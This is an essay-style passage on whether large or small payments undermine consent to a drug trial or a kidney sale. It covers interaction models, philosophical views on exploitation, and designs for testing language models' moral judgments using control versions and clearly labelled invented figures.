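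If money blinds people to risk, a given increase in risk should put them off less as pay rises. Higher pay also makes more people willing to join, but that is the purpose of an incentive and does not show that anyone's judgment has suffered. Nor is it evidence of poor judgment that some people will accept a serious risk for $60,000 and not for $3,000, since a sensible person might do the same.

We can write this as a model of willingness to join. Let *p* be the probability that someone agrees, *M* the payment and *R* the risk:

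log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *a* + *bM* + *cR* + *dMR*

The left side is the log odds of agreeing. We expect *b* to be positive, because people like money, and *c* to be negative, because they dislike risk. The last term is the interaction between payment and risk. One extra unit of risk changes the log odds by *c* + *dM*, which depends on the payment unless *d* is zero.

If large payments dull people's sensitivity to risk, *d* should be positive, offsetting more of the negative *c* as *M* rises. If *d* is zero, payment makes people more willing at every level of risk but leaves their sensitivity to risk unchanged. If *d* is negative, people become more sensitive to risk as the payment increases.

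The following figures are invented to show what each result would look like. They compare Maya's 1 in 200 risk with a risk ten times as high.

| Payment and assumption | Willing at 1 in 200 | Willing at 1 in 20 | Odds fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 40% | 10% | 6 |
| $60,000, sensitivity unchanged (*d* = 0) | 80% | 40% | 6 |
| $60,000, sensitivity dulled (*d* > 0) | 80% | 70% | 1.7 |
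| $60,000, sensitivity sharpened (*d* < 0) | 80% | 20% | 16 |

Four times as many people accept the higher risk in the second row as in the first, but the greater risk reduces the odds of acceptance by the same factor as it did at $3,000. Only the third row supports the claim about undue inducement.

Differences in raw percentages can be misleading near the top of the scale. Suppose that $60,000 persuaded 98% of people to accept the 1 in 200 risk. If their sensitivity to risk had not changed, 89% would accept the 1 in 20 risk. The drop would be only 9 percentage points, compared with 30 at $3,000, because nearly everyone accepted the lower risk. A researcher who compared the two drops directly might wrongly conclude that the larger payment had made people less sensitive to risk.

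Maya's story holds the risk at 1 in 200 and changes only the payment, which is the right way to test whether the payment changes a verdict on her consent. But the model also shows that this design cannot test whether payment changes people's sensitivity to risk, because that requires at least two levels of risk at each level of pay.

Even a positive *d* would not prove that anyone's consent was invalid. People might, for example, pay less attention to the risk because they trust a well-funded sponsor. And because *d* is an average, a value of zero could hide a few people like the committee's second applicant among many who weigh the risk carefully.

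### What experiments have found

In 2019, the committee advising HHS described the evidence as limited and inconclusive. The available evidence suggested that payment may not blind people to risk or reduce their understanding, and may even make them more cautious.

The most direct tests come from the physician Scott Halpern and his colleagues. In a 2004 study, they asked patients about hypothetical trials that varied in payment and risk. Higher pay made patients more willing to join and higher risk made them less willing, but the researchers did not find that higher pay significantly changed the effect of risk. In 2021 they published two randomised trials that offered people real incentives to join real studies, and again found no evidence of undue inducement. The 2021 result is more persuasive because people may treat a risk differently when they actually have to take it.

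However, all of these payments were far below $60,000. An interaction between pay and risk is also harder to detect than their separate effects, so failing to find one in a small study is weak evidence that none exists. The results make it unlikely that ordinary payments make most people much less sensitive to risk, but they don't show how twenty times the usual fee would affect someone who is about to lose her home.

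Higher pay might make people more careful, because they know that dangerous work often pays well and may treat a large payment as a warning. In experiments by Cynthia Cryder and colleagues, people offered more money thought that a study was riskier and looked more closely at information about its risks. If Maya reacts this way, $60,000 will make her suspect that the drug is worse than the recruiter admits.

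This complicates the test for blinding. Suppose people treat the risk as if it were *R*(1 + *kM*), where *k* is a positive number that measures how strongly they read pay as a sign of danger. The risk term in the model then becomes

*cR*(1 + *kM*) = *cR* + *ckMR*

Since *c* is negative and *k* is positive, the warning effect adds a negative amount, *ck*, to the interaction. If the money also impaired people's judgment, that would add a positive amount, and the two could cancel out. Both effects may therefore be present even when an experiment finds no interaction. Asking participants how dangerous they think the study is, as well as whether they would join, helps to separate the two effects.

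Experiments by the economist Sandro Ambuehl give some support to the other side. He found that when people stood to earn more by agreeing to something unpleasant, they looked for information in a way that favored agreeing. Someone offered $60,000 might read the testimonials of satisfied volunteers before the list of side effects, and so end up too optimistic.

But seeking information in this way is not always irrational. If an offer is good enough that only very bad news would change Maya's mind, she has less reason to study every minor drawback. Avoiding the very bad news would be worrying. The recruiter has told her the risk directly, so selective reading can do less damage than if she had to find the facts herself. This is a further reason for researchers to make sure every volunteer hears the main risks, whatever the payment.

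The experiments so far have not established that $60,000 would make Maya unable to weigh the risk. It would be reasonable to check her understanding more carefully at that price, but not to assume from the price alone that she has lost her capacity to decide.

### Models as reviewers of payments

General tests of medical ethics can give a misleading picture of how a model would judge payments. *MedEthicEval* (Jin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4 and Qwen2.5, on Chinese medical ethics. In one part, each of 236 questions contains a violation. An answer scores −1 if it misses the violation, 0 if it is too general to identify any problem, 1 if it identifies the violation, and 2 if it also explains the relevant guidelines. Qwen2.5 did best, averaging 0.87, and GPT-4 averaged 0.70, though both have much more capable successors.

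Every question in that part involves a violation, so a model that flagged everything could score very well. A trial reviewer that did the same would be useless, because it would reject Maya's $3,000 as well as her $60,000.

Jin and colleagues also varied how they asked about the violations. All six models did worst when the question led them to consider the benefits of an unethical decision. This is relevant to payment because a benefit as large as $60,000 might distract a model from the risk. But at least one of the published scores must be wrong, because Qwen2.5's overall average of 0.87 is below its averages for all five ways of asking, the lowest of which is 0.91.

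A more informative test would offer Maya $3,000 or $60,000 to join the drug trial, and the same two sums to fill in the harmless questionnaire that Grant and Sugarman mention. If a model treats large payments as impairing judgment about serious risks, it should rate her consent to the trial lower at $60,000 than at $3,000, and its rating for the questionnaire should hardly change. If its rating falls by the same amount in both cases, it is probably reacting to the size of the sum.

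## Exploitation and the sale of kidneys

People who object to paying Maya $60,000 think the offer is too high, but a company can also pay her too little. Suppose she has lost her home, and the recruiter, who knows this, offers her $500 when every other volunteer gets $3,000. He tells her the truth about the nerve damage and makes no threats. She thinks about it overnight, decides the money is worth the risk, and joins.

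Maya can weigh the choice, she knows the facts, and nobody is controlling her. Many people would still say the company has exploited her. Exploiting someone, in the moral sense, means taking unfair advantage of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) contrasts this with exploiting a weakness in a chess opponent's defence, which nobody condemns.

### A deal that benefits both sides

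In a standard example, someone charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker knows what she is buying and would much rather lose $1,000 than die, and the seller would much rather have the money than the water. Both gain, yet the seller seems to have taken unfair advantage of her. The example illustrates a point made by Alan Wertheimer, whose 1996 book *Exploitation* shaped most later work on the subject. Exploitation leaves the victim worse off than a fair deal would have, but it need not leave anyone worse off than before.

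The philosopher Stephen Wilkinson uses the word more narrowly, counting a deal as exploitation only if the terms are unfair and the consent is invalid. An article published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies questions this definition with the case of a friend who willingly takes a badly paid job, knowing what it involves. On Wilkinson's definition nobody has exploited her, even if she deserves more money. Wertheimer's usage is more convenient here because it leaves open whether exploitation affects consent.

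The seller may owe the hiker a rescue, like the passer-by who finds a man drowning. If so, demanding $1,000 for it would be coercion. Ferguson (2024), in *Exploitation’s grounding problem*, treats rescues at extortionate prices as coercion for this reason. Maya's case is less likely to involve this kind of coercion, since few people think the company owes her a place in its trial.

To say that $500 is unfair, we need some idea of a fair price. One proposal is that a fair price lets both sides gain equally. Suppose the company would pay up to $10,000 for a volunteer. Before she lost her home, Maya would have joined only for $2,000 or more, but now she would join for $200. At $500, she gains $300 and the company gains $9,500.

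Let *v* be the most the company would pay, *r* the least Maya would accept, and *p* the price. The mathematician John Nash argued that rational bargainers would choose the price that makes the product of their gains as large as possible:

(*p* − *r*)(*v* − *p*)

If both sides value each extra dollar equally, this product is largest when *p* = (*v* + *r*)/2, which splits the gain evenly. That price would have been $6,000 before Maya lost her home, and it is now $5,100. Her desperation has lowered her "fair" payment by $900, which seems backwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem using the example of a traveller who has to sell her phone cheaply because a burglar has emptied her hotel room.

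The equal-division standard also strangely implies that the hiker in the desert is exploiting the seller. If she values her life at $1 million and buys the water for $1,000, she receives 99.9% of the gain.

Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder focus instead on the weaker party's basic needs. They think that someone who meets a person in serious need should help, and that an exploiter treats the need as a chance to make money. Their view fits Maya's case well, but it is hard to work out a fair price from it. A customer who buys one apple from a poor stallholder surely doesn't have to pay enough to feed her for a year. The view also leaves out cases where no basic need is at stake, such as a rich man cheating another rich man over a yacht.

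Wertheimer's test is the price that a competitive market would produce if neither side could take special advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. The $3,000 that other volunteers get is a reasonable estimate of that price. But if most volunteers are destitute, competition among them may keep the price low for everyone. Wertheimer allows for this by saying that the market price may be non-exploitative without being just. Kuyumcuoğlu writes in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* that Sample finds the test conservative.

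Hillel Steiner thinks exploitation requires an earlier injustice. In his view, the company exploits Maya if it gains more, and she gains less, than they would have if nobody had wronged her before. Matt Zwolinski objects with the case of a traveller who is stranded in the desert through her own poor planning. A rescuer who demands everything she owns exploits her, although she has suffered no earlier injustice.

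| Standard of fairness | What the company should pay Maya | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | $5,100 | The amount falls as she becomes more desperate |
| Basic needs | Enough for food and shelter | It is unclear for how long |
| A competitive market | About $3,000 | A market full of destitute people may set a low price |
| No earlier injustice | What she would have got if nobody had wronged her | This could be $500 if her poverty is bad luck |

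A price of $500 is too low by the first three standards, and it may be too low by the fourth, depending on how Maya became poor. So it is a fairly safe example of an unfair price, even though philosophers disagree about what price would be fair.

### How can an unfair deal be worse than no deal?

The company could have ignored Maya, and she would then have had neither the risk nor the $500. By her own estimate she would have been worse off. This makes it surprisingly hard to explain what the company did wrong:

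1. The company may leave Maya out of the trial.
2. Enrolling her for $500 makes her better off than leaving her out, she consents, and it harms nobody else.
3. If a deal makes both sides better off, both consent, and it harms nobody else, then making it is not morally worse than making no deal.
4. An act that is no worse than a permissible act is itself permissible.
5. Therefore the company may enroll Maya for $500.

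Philosophers call the third premise the non-worseness claim. Most who write about exploitation doubt it, but they disagree about what to say instead.

In *The Ethics of Price Gouging*, Zwolinski (2008) argues that the law should not stop sellers from raising prices after a disaster, and that sellers who do so do nothing morally impermissible. In *Price Gouging, Non-Worseness, and Distributive Justice* (2009), he explains how the non-worseness claim supports the moral argument. We do not usually blame someone who stays at home and sells nothing, though his neighbors get even less from him. Zwolinski allows that the claim may not show that sellers who raise prices are virtuous.

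A case about a collapsing building casts doubt on this reasoning. You can save one child by holding open an escape route, which will crush both your arms. You could save two children by holding it open slightly wider, with the same injury. Most people think it is permissible to save nobody, because the sacrifice is so great, but wrong to save only one. Yet saving one is surely no worse than saving none, so an act can be at least as good as a permissible act and still be wrong.

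Zwolinski could answer that the second child has a complaint, whereas Maya is the only person on the other side of the company's deal. But we can change the rescue so that it also affects just one person. If you could save both of a man's legs as easily as one, it would be wrong to save only one, even though he would prefer that to losing both. So a person who gains may still have a complaint about how little he gained.

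Wertheimer and others describe the company's duty as conditional. The company does not have to deal with Maya, but if it does, it must deal fairly. Many duties work this way, such as the duty to keep a promise if you make one. But the company can also satisfy its duty by not dealing with Maya at all, which is the result she likes least. If its managers would never agree to pay her more than $500, the duty seems to require them to give her nothing.

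One could soften this by saying that an unfair deal is worse than no deal only if the stronger party could have offered a fair one. The company could easily have paid Maya $3,000 but chose to pay $500, while a firm with no trial to offer made no such choice. This explains why we blame the company more than bystanders. But the softened view still implies that ignoring Maya would have been better than underpaying her, which would be hard to explain to her.

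In *The Exploitation Problem*, Horton (2019) looks for a way to avoid the conclusion that we should leave people to suffer rather than exploit them. He rejects the first premise of the argument for that conclusion. Muñoz describes the case Horton uses in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*. Bob needs $1,000 for a procedure to save his eyesight. You offer him the money only if he works in your sweatshop for 100 days, 16 hours a day with no breaks. His labor is worth much more than $1,000 to you, so you could give him easier work and still break even.

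Horton holds that you act wrongly if you let someone suffer a serious harm that you could have prevented without making anyone worse off or breaking a moral rule. You should therefore at least offer Bob the deal on which you break even, and it is wrong either to ignore him or to exploit him. In Maya's case, this would mean that if joining the trial would spare her a significant harm, the company must be willing to pay her up to $10,000, the price at which it is no worse off than without her. It would also mean that firms act wrongly if they could help destitute people at no net cost but never approach them.

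Muñoz objects that the exploiter may have no way to break even. Suppose your only options are to keep the $1,000, give it to Bob, or put him in the sweatshop. Giving the money away is costly, so you do not have to do it. Horton's principle then no longer makes it wrong to keep the money, and the puzzle returns. Horton could say that exploiting Bob is permissible when no break-even deal is possible, but you would still be using his desperation to enrich yourself. Muñoz also notes that some readers may reject the principle itself, since giving bone marrow seems optional even when someone fully compensates the donor.

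Muñoz thinks that what we may do depends on both moral reasons and prerogatives to refuse certain sacrifices. He rejects the idea that we can rank acts on a single scale and call everything above a certain point permissible. You may refuse to enter the collapsing building because you have a prerogative to keep your arms, but that prerogative does not excuse you for saving one child when saving two would require no greater sacrifice. He extends this reasoning to exploitation, where it faces an extra difficulty. Saving the second child requires no further sacrifice, but paying Maya $3,000 instead of $500 costs the company another $2,500. Someone who uses this reasoning to condemn the company must also explain why the chance of a larger profit does not excuse it in the way that the loss of an arm would excuse you.

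### Can consent make an unfair price permissible?

Ferguson answers the puzzle by appealing to consent. He agrees that dealing with someone on unfair terms is ordinarily wrong, but he thinks the person can waive her claim to fair terms, just as she can waive her claim not to be touched. In his view, if Maya's consent to $500 is valid, the company does not wrong her by paying so little.

Ferguson gives two reasons to think people can validly consent to an unfair deal that benefits them. First, they validly consent to deals that harm them, such as buying cigarettes or lottery tickets, so it would be odd if they could not consent to an unfair one that benefits them. Second, they can give things away. Ferguson had an old smartwatch worth about $75. He considered selling it to a neighbor for $20, then gave it to him for nothing. If the owner may sell at the fair price or ask for no money, he can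 presumably accept a price in between. Ferguson thinks the same is true of a person's labor.

But unlike Maya, someone who lets a neighbor have a watch for $20 does not want more for it. Ferguson considers this difference and replies that one party may not know what the other would have liked to receive, so whether he wronged her would depend partly on luck. This reply hardly applies to Maya's recruiter, who offers her $500 because he knows she wants more and cannot hold out for it.

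Minimum wage laws raise another difficulty, since workers cannot waive them. A defender of such laws might say that the right to fair pay protects workers' interests and that letting them give it up would defeat its purpose. Ferguson answers that if Maya's interests gave her an unwaivable right to fair pay, they should also give her a right to a place in the trial, because leaving her out harms her interests even more. This is a good answer if we consider only Maya, but it is less convincing for a whole group of volunteers, who may all earn more if none of them can accept $500.

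Even if Ferguson is right, valid consent removes only the objection that the company wrongs Maya. The recruiter could still show contempt for poor people by the way he sets his prices. Ferguson also leaves aside whether others may interfere with the deal.

These disagreements affect how we should interpret a model's answers. Wertheimer could agree with the answer that Maya's consent is valid but the company treated her wrongly. The answer that her consent is valid and the company did nothing impermissible fits Zwolinski's view. Neither answer is an obvious mistake.

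### Too much and too little at once

People who object to a payment as exploitative usually think it is too small, so paying Maya more would answer their complaint. But it would also strengthen the complaint about undue inducement, which is that the payment is too large.

Let *F* be the lowest fair payment, and let *U* be the lowest payment that would stop her from weighing the risk properly. A payment *p* escapes both complaints if

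*F* ≤ *p* < *U*

Such a payment exists only if *F* is less than *U*. For Maya in ordinary circumstances, this condition is probably easy to meet. If $3,000 is fair and she could still think clearly about $60,000, a wide range of payments is acceptable.

Destitution could close the gap. The fair payment stays at $3,000, or rises if fairness depends on her basic needs, but a smaller sum than before may overwhelm her. Suppose that anything above $2,000 would stop her from thinking about her nerves.

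| Payment to destitute Maya | Is it unfairly low? | Does it impair her judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | Yes | No |
| $2,500 | Yes | Yes |
| $3,000 | No | Yes |

A critic could consistently make both complaints about a payment of $2,500, because it would be small compared with what the company gets from Maya and large compared with what she has. On these invented figures, every price is open to at least one of the complaints.

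However, the company does not have to treat *U* as fixed. It can give Maya time to decide, check that she understands the risk, and spread the payments over the trial. These measures may help her think clearly about a larger sum, but they do not make $500 fair. So the sensible policy is to set a fair price first and then protect her judgment, rather than underpay her to protect it. The experiments on payment and risk also give little reason to think that $2,000 would overwhelm most people, though they do not settle how it would affect someone in Maya's position.

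Emanuel argues that a payment cannot be an undue inducement when a trial's risks are reasonable. If he is right, there is no upper limit on payment, and any fair payment is acceptable in a trial that deserves approval.

Some critics would object at every price, because they think certain things should not be for sale or that the company takes advantage of Maya's poverty however well it pays. Testing a model on all three payments would help to identify the objection behind its answers. An objection to exploitation should weaken as the payment rises, while an objection to undue inducement should grow stronger. If the objection is equally strong from $500 to $60,000, it is probably to the trade itself.

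Paying nothing removes the risk of undue inducement completely. For most of the world's kidney donors, that is the rule.

### Would a ban help Maya?

Most healthy people can live with one kidney. Hospitals accept donated kidneys from patients' relatives and friends, and sometimes from strangers, and we usually admire the donors. But almost every country forbids people to sell a kidney. In the United States, the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 makes it a crime to buy or sell an organ for transplant, although donors may recover reasonable costs such as travel, housing and lost wages. India and the United Kingdom also ban the trade. Iran, the best-known exception, has an official system for paying living donors.

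Suppose that Maya, still destitute, wants to sell a kidney for $30,000. She would be allowed to give it away. The philosopher Janet Radcliffe Richards and colleagues (1998), in *The Case for Allowing Kidney Sales*, argue that her poverty is a poor reason to stop her from selling it. In outline:

1. People like Maya choose to sell a kidney because their other options are worse.
2. A ban removes this option and does not improve the others.
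3. Therefore a ban leaves them with a worse set of options.

If we think poverty has left Maya with too few choices, taking away the best one is an odd response. Radcliffe Richards and colleagues add that rich people are allowed to take up dangerous sports for pleasure, and that anyone is allowed to do dangerous work for high pay. They see no reason to think that a poor person who sells a kidney to escape debt needs more protection from her own decisions than they do.

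This does not show that the price is fair. A person's best option can still be exploitative, like the $1,000 bottle of water. But if the price is the problem, a government could set a minimum price instead of banning sales. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that forbidding an exorbitant price can lead a seller with no competitors to offer a reasonable one. A minimum price could similarly lead a hospital to pay Maya $50,000 if it would rather do that than go without her kidney. But if no buyer could afford more than $30,000, a higher minimum would prevent the sale.

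A government could also change the second premise by giving Maya money. The philosopher Allen Wood distinguishes interfering with exploitative deals from redistributing resources so that people no longer need to accept them. If Maya had somewhere to live and enough to eat, a ban would harm her much less. But a ban alone would not help her pay rent, and Wood warns that blocking exploitative deals can leave vulnerable people even worse off.

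### The sellers in Chennai

The first premise may also be false, because people can be wrong about what selling will do for them. Madhav Goyal and colleagues interviewed 305 people in Chennai who had sold a kidney an average of six years earlier (*Economic and Health Consequences of Selling a Kidney in India*, 2002). The sellers had received $1,070 on average, and 96% had sold to pay off debts.

Despite the payment, about three quarters of the sellers were still in debt at the time of the survey. Their average family income had fallen by a third since the operation, and more of them were living below the poverty line. About 86% reported that their health had deteriorated, and 79% said they would not recommend that others in the same position sell a kidney.

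These figures are discouraging for anyone who thinks that selling a kidney is a way out of poverty. The survey had no comparison group of people who were equally in debt but kept both kidneys, so we can't tell exactly how much of the decline the operation caused. Some sellers might have become poorer anyway. Still, a seller who is in debt six years after selling a kidney to clear her debts did not get what she wanted.

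In the survey, middlemen and clinics had promised the sellers about a third more than they paid, so many of the sellers had agreed to a deal that the buyers did not honor. If a buyer promises Maya $30,000 and never intends to pay more than $22,500, he lies about a fact that matters to her decision, and most specialists would say that her consent is invalid. This explanation does not depend on her poverty, and a truthful buyer might have her valid consent even if she is just as poor.

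The sellers' advice to others would not settle whether consent is valid either, because someone can validly consent to an operation and later regret it. But if most former sellers would advise against selling a kidney, a clinic that does not tell Maya this is leaving out something she would want to know.

Both sides of the debate can use these results. Opponents of a market can say that sellers were harmed in the very respect in which the money was expected to help them. Supporters can say that dishonest middlemen flourish when the trade is illegal or badly regulated, and that a public agency could pay sellers in full and provide medical care afterwards. The survey did not study such an agency, so its results don't settle the disagreement.

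### Can an option harm someone who takes it?

In *Imposing Options on People in Poverty*, Simon Rippon (2014) argues that Radcliffe Richards and colleagues would be mistaken even if every seller judged her own situation correctly. Their argument seems to assume that an extra option cannot hurt Maya because she can always refuse it, but having to refuse an option is different from not having it.

Suppose Maya is behind with her rent. If nobody can sell a kidney, her landlord may accept that she has no way to pay. Once a legal market exists, he can ask why she doesn't sell one. Her relatives may ask too, and a court or a welfare office might treat the kidney as an asset she could sell. She can still refuse, but people will hold her responsible for the consequences.

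Maya's order of preference might then be:

1. There is no market, and others accept that she cannot pay.
2. There is a market, and she sells.
3. There is a market, and she refuses and loses her home.

With a market, she sells because the second outcome is better than the third. She would have been better off without a market, because the first outcome is better than both. Her willingness to sell therefore doesn't prove that a ban harms her.

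This shows that the argument from the best of bad options is incomplete, but not how often the extra option would do harm. If Maya's landlord is about to evict her whether or not there is a market, the first outcome is not available, and the sale may help her. Luke Semrau replies in *The Best Argument Against Kidney Sales Fails* (2015) that Rippon treats two kinds of pressure as one, that only one of them is harmful on Rippon's own account, and that a regulated market could easily avoid that kind. For example, a law could forbid creditors and welfare offices from taking a person's kidneys into account, though it would be harder to stop relatives from doing so.

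Rippon's reasoning could also apply to unpleasant jobs. People expect Maya to take a cleaning job if she can't pay her rent, and few would ban cleaning jobs to spare her that pressure. Someone who wants to ban only kidney sales has to explain why pressure to undergo surgery is worse. It plausibly is, because we normally let people refuse an operation without justifying themselves.

The philosopher Debra Satz (2010), in *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale*, includes weak agency among her broader concerns about certain markets. Weak agency means people know too little about what they are agreeing to, or cannot foresee its consequences well enough, to protect their own interests. The Chennai sellers' later advice suggests that many had not understood what the sale would mean for them. Better information, a waiting period and an independent adviser could reduce this problem for Maya. If they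 worked, weak agency would no longer be a reason to doubt her consent.

Satz's other concern is inequality. In an open market, kidneys would mostly pass from poorer people to richer ones. A public agency could buy the kidneys and allocate them by medical need, giving poor and rich patients the same chance of a transplant, but the sellers would still be mostly poor. A critic may reasonably think that a society should not make its supply of organs depend on some of its members being desperate, even though many dangerous jobs are also done mostly by poor people.

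She also discusses the anthropologist Lawrence Cohen's finding that moneylenders in parts of India had come to see kidneys as security for loans, which supports Rippon's worry with an actual case. A woman who never wants to sell a kidney may find it harder to borrow because her neighbors are willing to sell theirs. Her complaint is about the market's effect on her, and it could be justified even if each of her neighbors gave valid consent.

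### What Americans would allow

In *Paying for Kidneys?* (2019), Julio Elías, Nicola Lacetera and Mario Macis asked 2,666 Americans to choose between unpaid donation and systems that paid donors. The paid systems differed in the amount ($30,000 or $100,000), whether it came as cash, and whether the patient or a public agency paid. The researchers also varied how many additional transplants a system would produce.

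Many participants either supported or opposed payment regardless of how many transplants it would bring. About 20% would switch from opposing it to supporting it if it increased transplants enough. They may think that payment is wrong but that saving enough lives would justify it.

Participants objected most to direct payment by patients, which they considered unfair. This finding helps separate objections about consent from objections about fairness. If Maya gets $30,000 in cash, her need for the money and the risk of the operation are the same whether a patient or an agency pays. Someone who accepts payment by an agency but rejects payment by a patient is therefore probably worried that rich patients would get kidneys that poor patients could not afford, and not about Maya's consent.

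### Three verdicts on one sale

People who argue about kidney sales often move from one conclusion to another without saying so. Someone who is sure that the trade is exploitative may conclude that the sellers do not really consent, or that the law must stop them, but each of these further conclusions needs its own argument.

| Claim | Reasons that support it directly | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
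| Maya's consent is invalid | The buyer lied to her, or she could not weigh the offer | Whether a well-informed seller could consent |
| The buyer acts wrongly | The price is unfair, or he takes advantage of her poverty | Whether her consent is valid and whether the law should intervene |
| The law should ban sales | A market would put harmful pressure on poor people or increase inequality | Whether this buyer or this seller does anything wrong |

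The second claim can be true without the third. Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, defends the view that employment can be wrongfully exploitative even though third parties should not prevent it, given that the worker consents and benefits. One could hold the same view about kidney sales. The third claim can also be true without the second, since a market may, if Rippon is right, harm poor people even when every buyer is honest and pays a fair price.

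This makes a model's answer to "Is it wrong to sell a kidney?" hard to interpret. The question does not distinguish between the three claims, and a model may also say "yes" only because the sale is a crime in most countries. Arbel and, separately, Almeida and colleagues gave models consent stories about a toy, an operation, sex and a police search, so their results do not show how a model would judge Maya's sale.

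A clearer test would set the story in a country where sales are legal and include separate questions about whether Maya's consent is valid, whether the buyer acts permissibly, and whether the law should change. It would also compare a sale for $30,000 with an unpaid donation, with Maya equally well informed in both cases. If a model accepts her consent to the donation but not to the sale, it should be able to explain how the money makes her less able to decide. A model can accept her consent in both cases and still favor a ban without contradicting itself.

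## How to tell a judgment about consent from other reactions

Suppose a model accepts Maya's consent to the drug trial when the recruiter tells her about the nerve damage and rejects it when he lies about it. The model could be judging whether her consent is valid, but it would give the same answers if it responded negatively to any story in which someone lies.

The lie keeps Maya from knowing about the risk, which is what matters for her consent. It also adds a wrongdoer to the story, and perhaps words such as "lied" and "concealed", which writers mostly use when they are about to condemn someone. A model trained on their writing could learn to answer "not valid" after such words, regardless of what Maya knew. Threats cause the same problem, since people tend to disapprove of a bullying manager whether or not Maya is afraid of him.

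### The control version

In a control version, the recruiter still lies, but the lie doesn't affect Maya's decision. Before she meets him, she has read about the nerve damage in a medical journal and decided to accept the risk. When he says the drug has no lasting side effects, she knows this is false and joins anyway.

| Version | What Maya has read | What the recruiter tells her | Her consent |
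|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | The drug can damage nerves, and she accepts this | The drug can damage nerves | Valid |
| Control | The drug can damage nerves, and she accepts this | The drug has no lasting side effects | Valid |
| Deceived | Nothing about nerve damage | The drug has no lasting side effects | Invalid, according to most specialists |

The honest and control versions differ only in what the recruiter says, and the control and deceived versions differ only in what Maya knows. Maya learns about the risk from the same source in the honest and control versions. Having her learn about it from the recruiter in the honest version would be more natural, but it would add a second difference between those two versions.

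A volunteer who catches the recruiter in one lie has reason to doubt everything else he says, and a reader might question her consent because of that doubt. The story should therefore make clear that she has read about all the important risks and that his other statements are true. The narrator should also describe his statement in the same words in both versions, because using "says" in the control version and "lies" in the deceived one would put an alarming word in only one of them.

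In the control version for a threat, Maya could have already handed in her notice to start a better job on Monday when the manager threatens to dismiss her. In the control version for a large payment, she could have a brother with the disease and be determined to join the trial even if it paid nothing.

An older benchmark, *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), used a similar design. In each of its stories, someone's act comes with a harm. In one, an architect's renovation closes a popular park for a while. The park would have stayed open without the renovation in one version of the story, while in another the city would have closed it anyway. People, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 all judged the act more permissible when the harm was unavoidable. Both versions include the harm, so at least in these stories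 the two models responded to more than the mention of it.

Fränken and colleagues had GPT-4 write the stories and found that it could not reliably distinguish harm that serves as a means from harm that is a side effect, so they had to check the basic stories themselves before generating the variants. Anyone who asks a model to write control versions should likewise check that the lie plays no part in the decision to consent.

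### Dividing a drop of 75 points

Suppose a researcher gives a language model each version of Maya's story 100 times and asks whether it is morally permissible for the company to give her the drug. The figures are invented.

| Version | Runs in which the model answers "permissible" |
|---|---|
| Honest | 90 |
| Control | 40 |
| Deceived | 15 |

If the researcher had used only the honest and deceived versions, the drop of 75 percentage points would look like strong evidence that the model understands consent. The control version divides it:

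90 − 15 = (90 − 40) + (40 − 15) = 50 + 25

The presence of the lie accounts for 50 points, even though the lie deceives nobody in the control version. Its effect on Maya's decision accounts for only 25. The model's usual verdict also changes from "permissible" to "not permissible" between the honest and control versions, although her consent is valid in both. It should change between the control and deceived versions, but there it stays the same.

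The 25 points could be partly luck, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If *p* is the chance of a "permissible" answer and *n* the number of runs, the variance of the observed rate is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The variances of two independent rates add up, so the standard error of the difference is

√(0.40 × 0.60/100 + 0.15 × 0.85/100) = √0.003675 ≈ 0.061

or about 6 points. A 95% range is therefore roughly 13 to 37 points, and luck alone is an unlikely explanation. With one run per version, the researcher could conclude almost nothing. A model that answers "permissible" 40% of the time disagrees with itself in 48% of pairs of runs on an identical story.

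The standard error assumes that the runs are independent, and it applies only to these exact texts. Dividing the drop into 50 and 25 also assumes that the lie provokes the same disapproval whether or not it works, which may be false. People often condemn a successful wrong more than a failed attempt, and if the model does too, some of the 25 points are still a reaction to the recruiter.

The model may also respond negatively to any story in which someone faces a risk she does not know about. A fourth version can test this. Nobody has discovered the nerve damage, and the recruiter sincerely tells Maya that the drug has no lasting side effects. She knows no more than in the deceived version, but nobody has lied to her, and her consent is valid by the usual standards.

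| | Maya knows about the risk | Maya does not know |
|---|---|---|
| The recruiter is sincere | 90 | 85 |
| The recruiter lies | 40 | 15 |

On these figures, ignorance lowers the score by 5 points when the recruiter is sincere and by 25 when he lies. The additional 20-point drop, with a standard error of about 8, comes from the combination of ignorance and lying, which is what being deceived consists of. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) uses the same kind of design for a different problem. A model that reads a dilemma in Chinese usually also reasons in Chinese, so the researchers had models read in one language and reason in another to measure the effects of input and reasoning language separately.

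### Why permissibility is not enough

The 50-point drop between the honest and control versions is not necessarily a mistake. The company has tried to deceive a volunteer about a serious risk. One could reasonably accept that her consent is valid and still think the company should not give her the drug, perhaps because nobody should trust it to run a trial.

The researcher can only find out whether this is the model's judgment by asking about her consent as well. The invented results below are for two models that give identical answers about permissibility.

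| Percentage of "yes" answers | Honest | Control | Deceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models: May the company give Maya the drug? | 90 | 40 | 15 |
| Model A: Is her consent valid? | 95 | 90 | 30 |
| Model B: Is her consent valid? | 95 | 35 | 30 |

Model A's answers about consent depend on what Maya knows. In the control version, it criticizes the company's conduct but still judges that she made an informed choice. Model B rejects her consent as soon as the recruiter lies, and its further drop of 5 points could easily be due to chance. The answers about permissibility could not have shown this difference.

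Asking the model a factual question also helps, such as whether Maya knew about the nerve damage when she joined. If it answers no for the control version, it has misread the story, and its verdict on her consent doesn't show how it judges informed volunteers.

### One version per conversation

When a model sees the control and deceived versions side by side, the contrast can reveal what the researcher is testing. The model may then give different verdicts because the comparison suggests they should differ, or matching verdicts for the sake of consistency. *The Generative Reasonable Person* used separate sessions to prevent both effects.

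Order can matter too. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) points out that people often find a bad deed less serious after hearing about a worse one. A model that does the same might judge the control version almost innocent straight after reading the deceived one. The paper presented its dilemmas one at a time and did not test whether showing them in sequence would change the models' answers.

It is also sensible to ask about consent and permissibility in separate sessions. Otherwise, a model that has just condemned the company may judge Maya's consent invalid in order to stay consistent. Each session must start without memory of the others.

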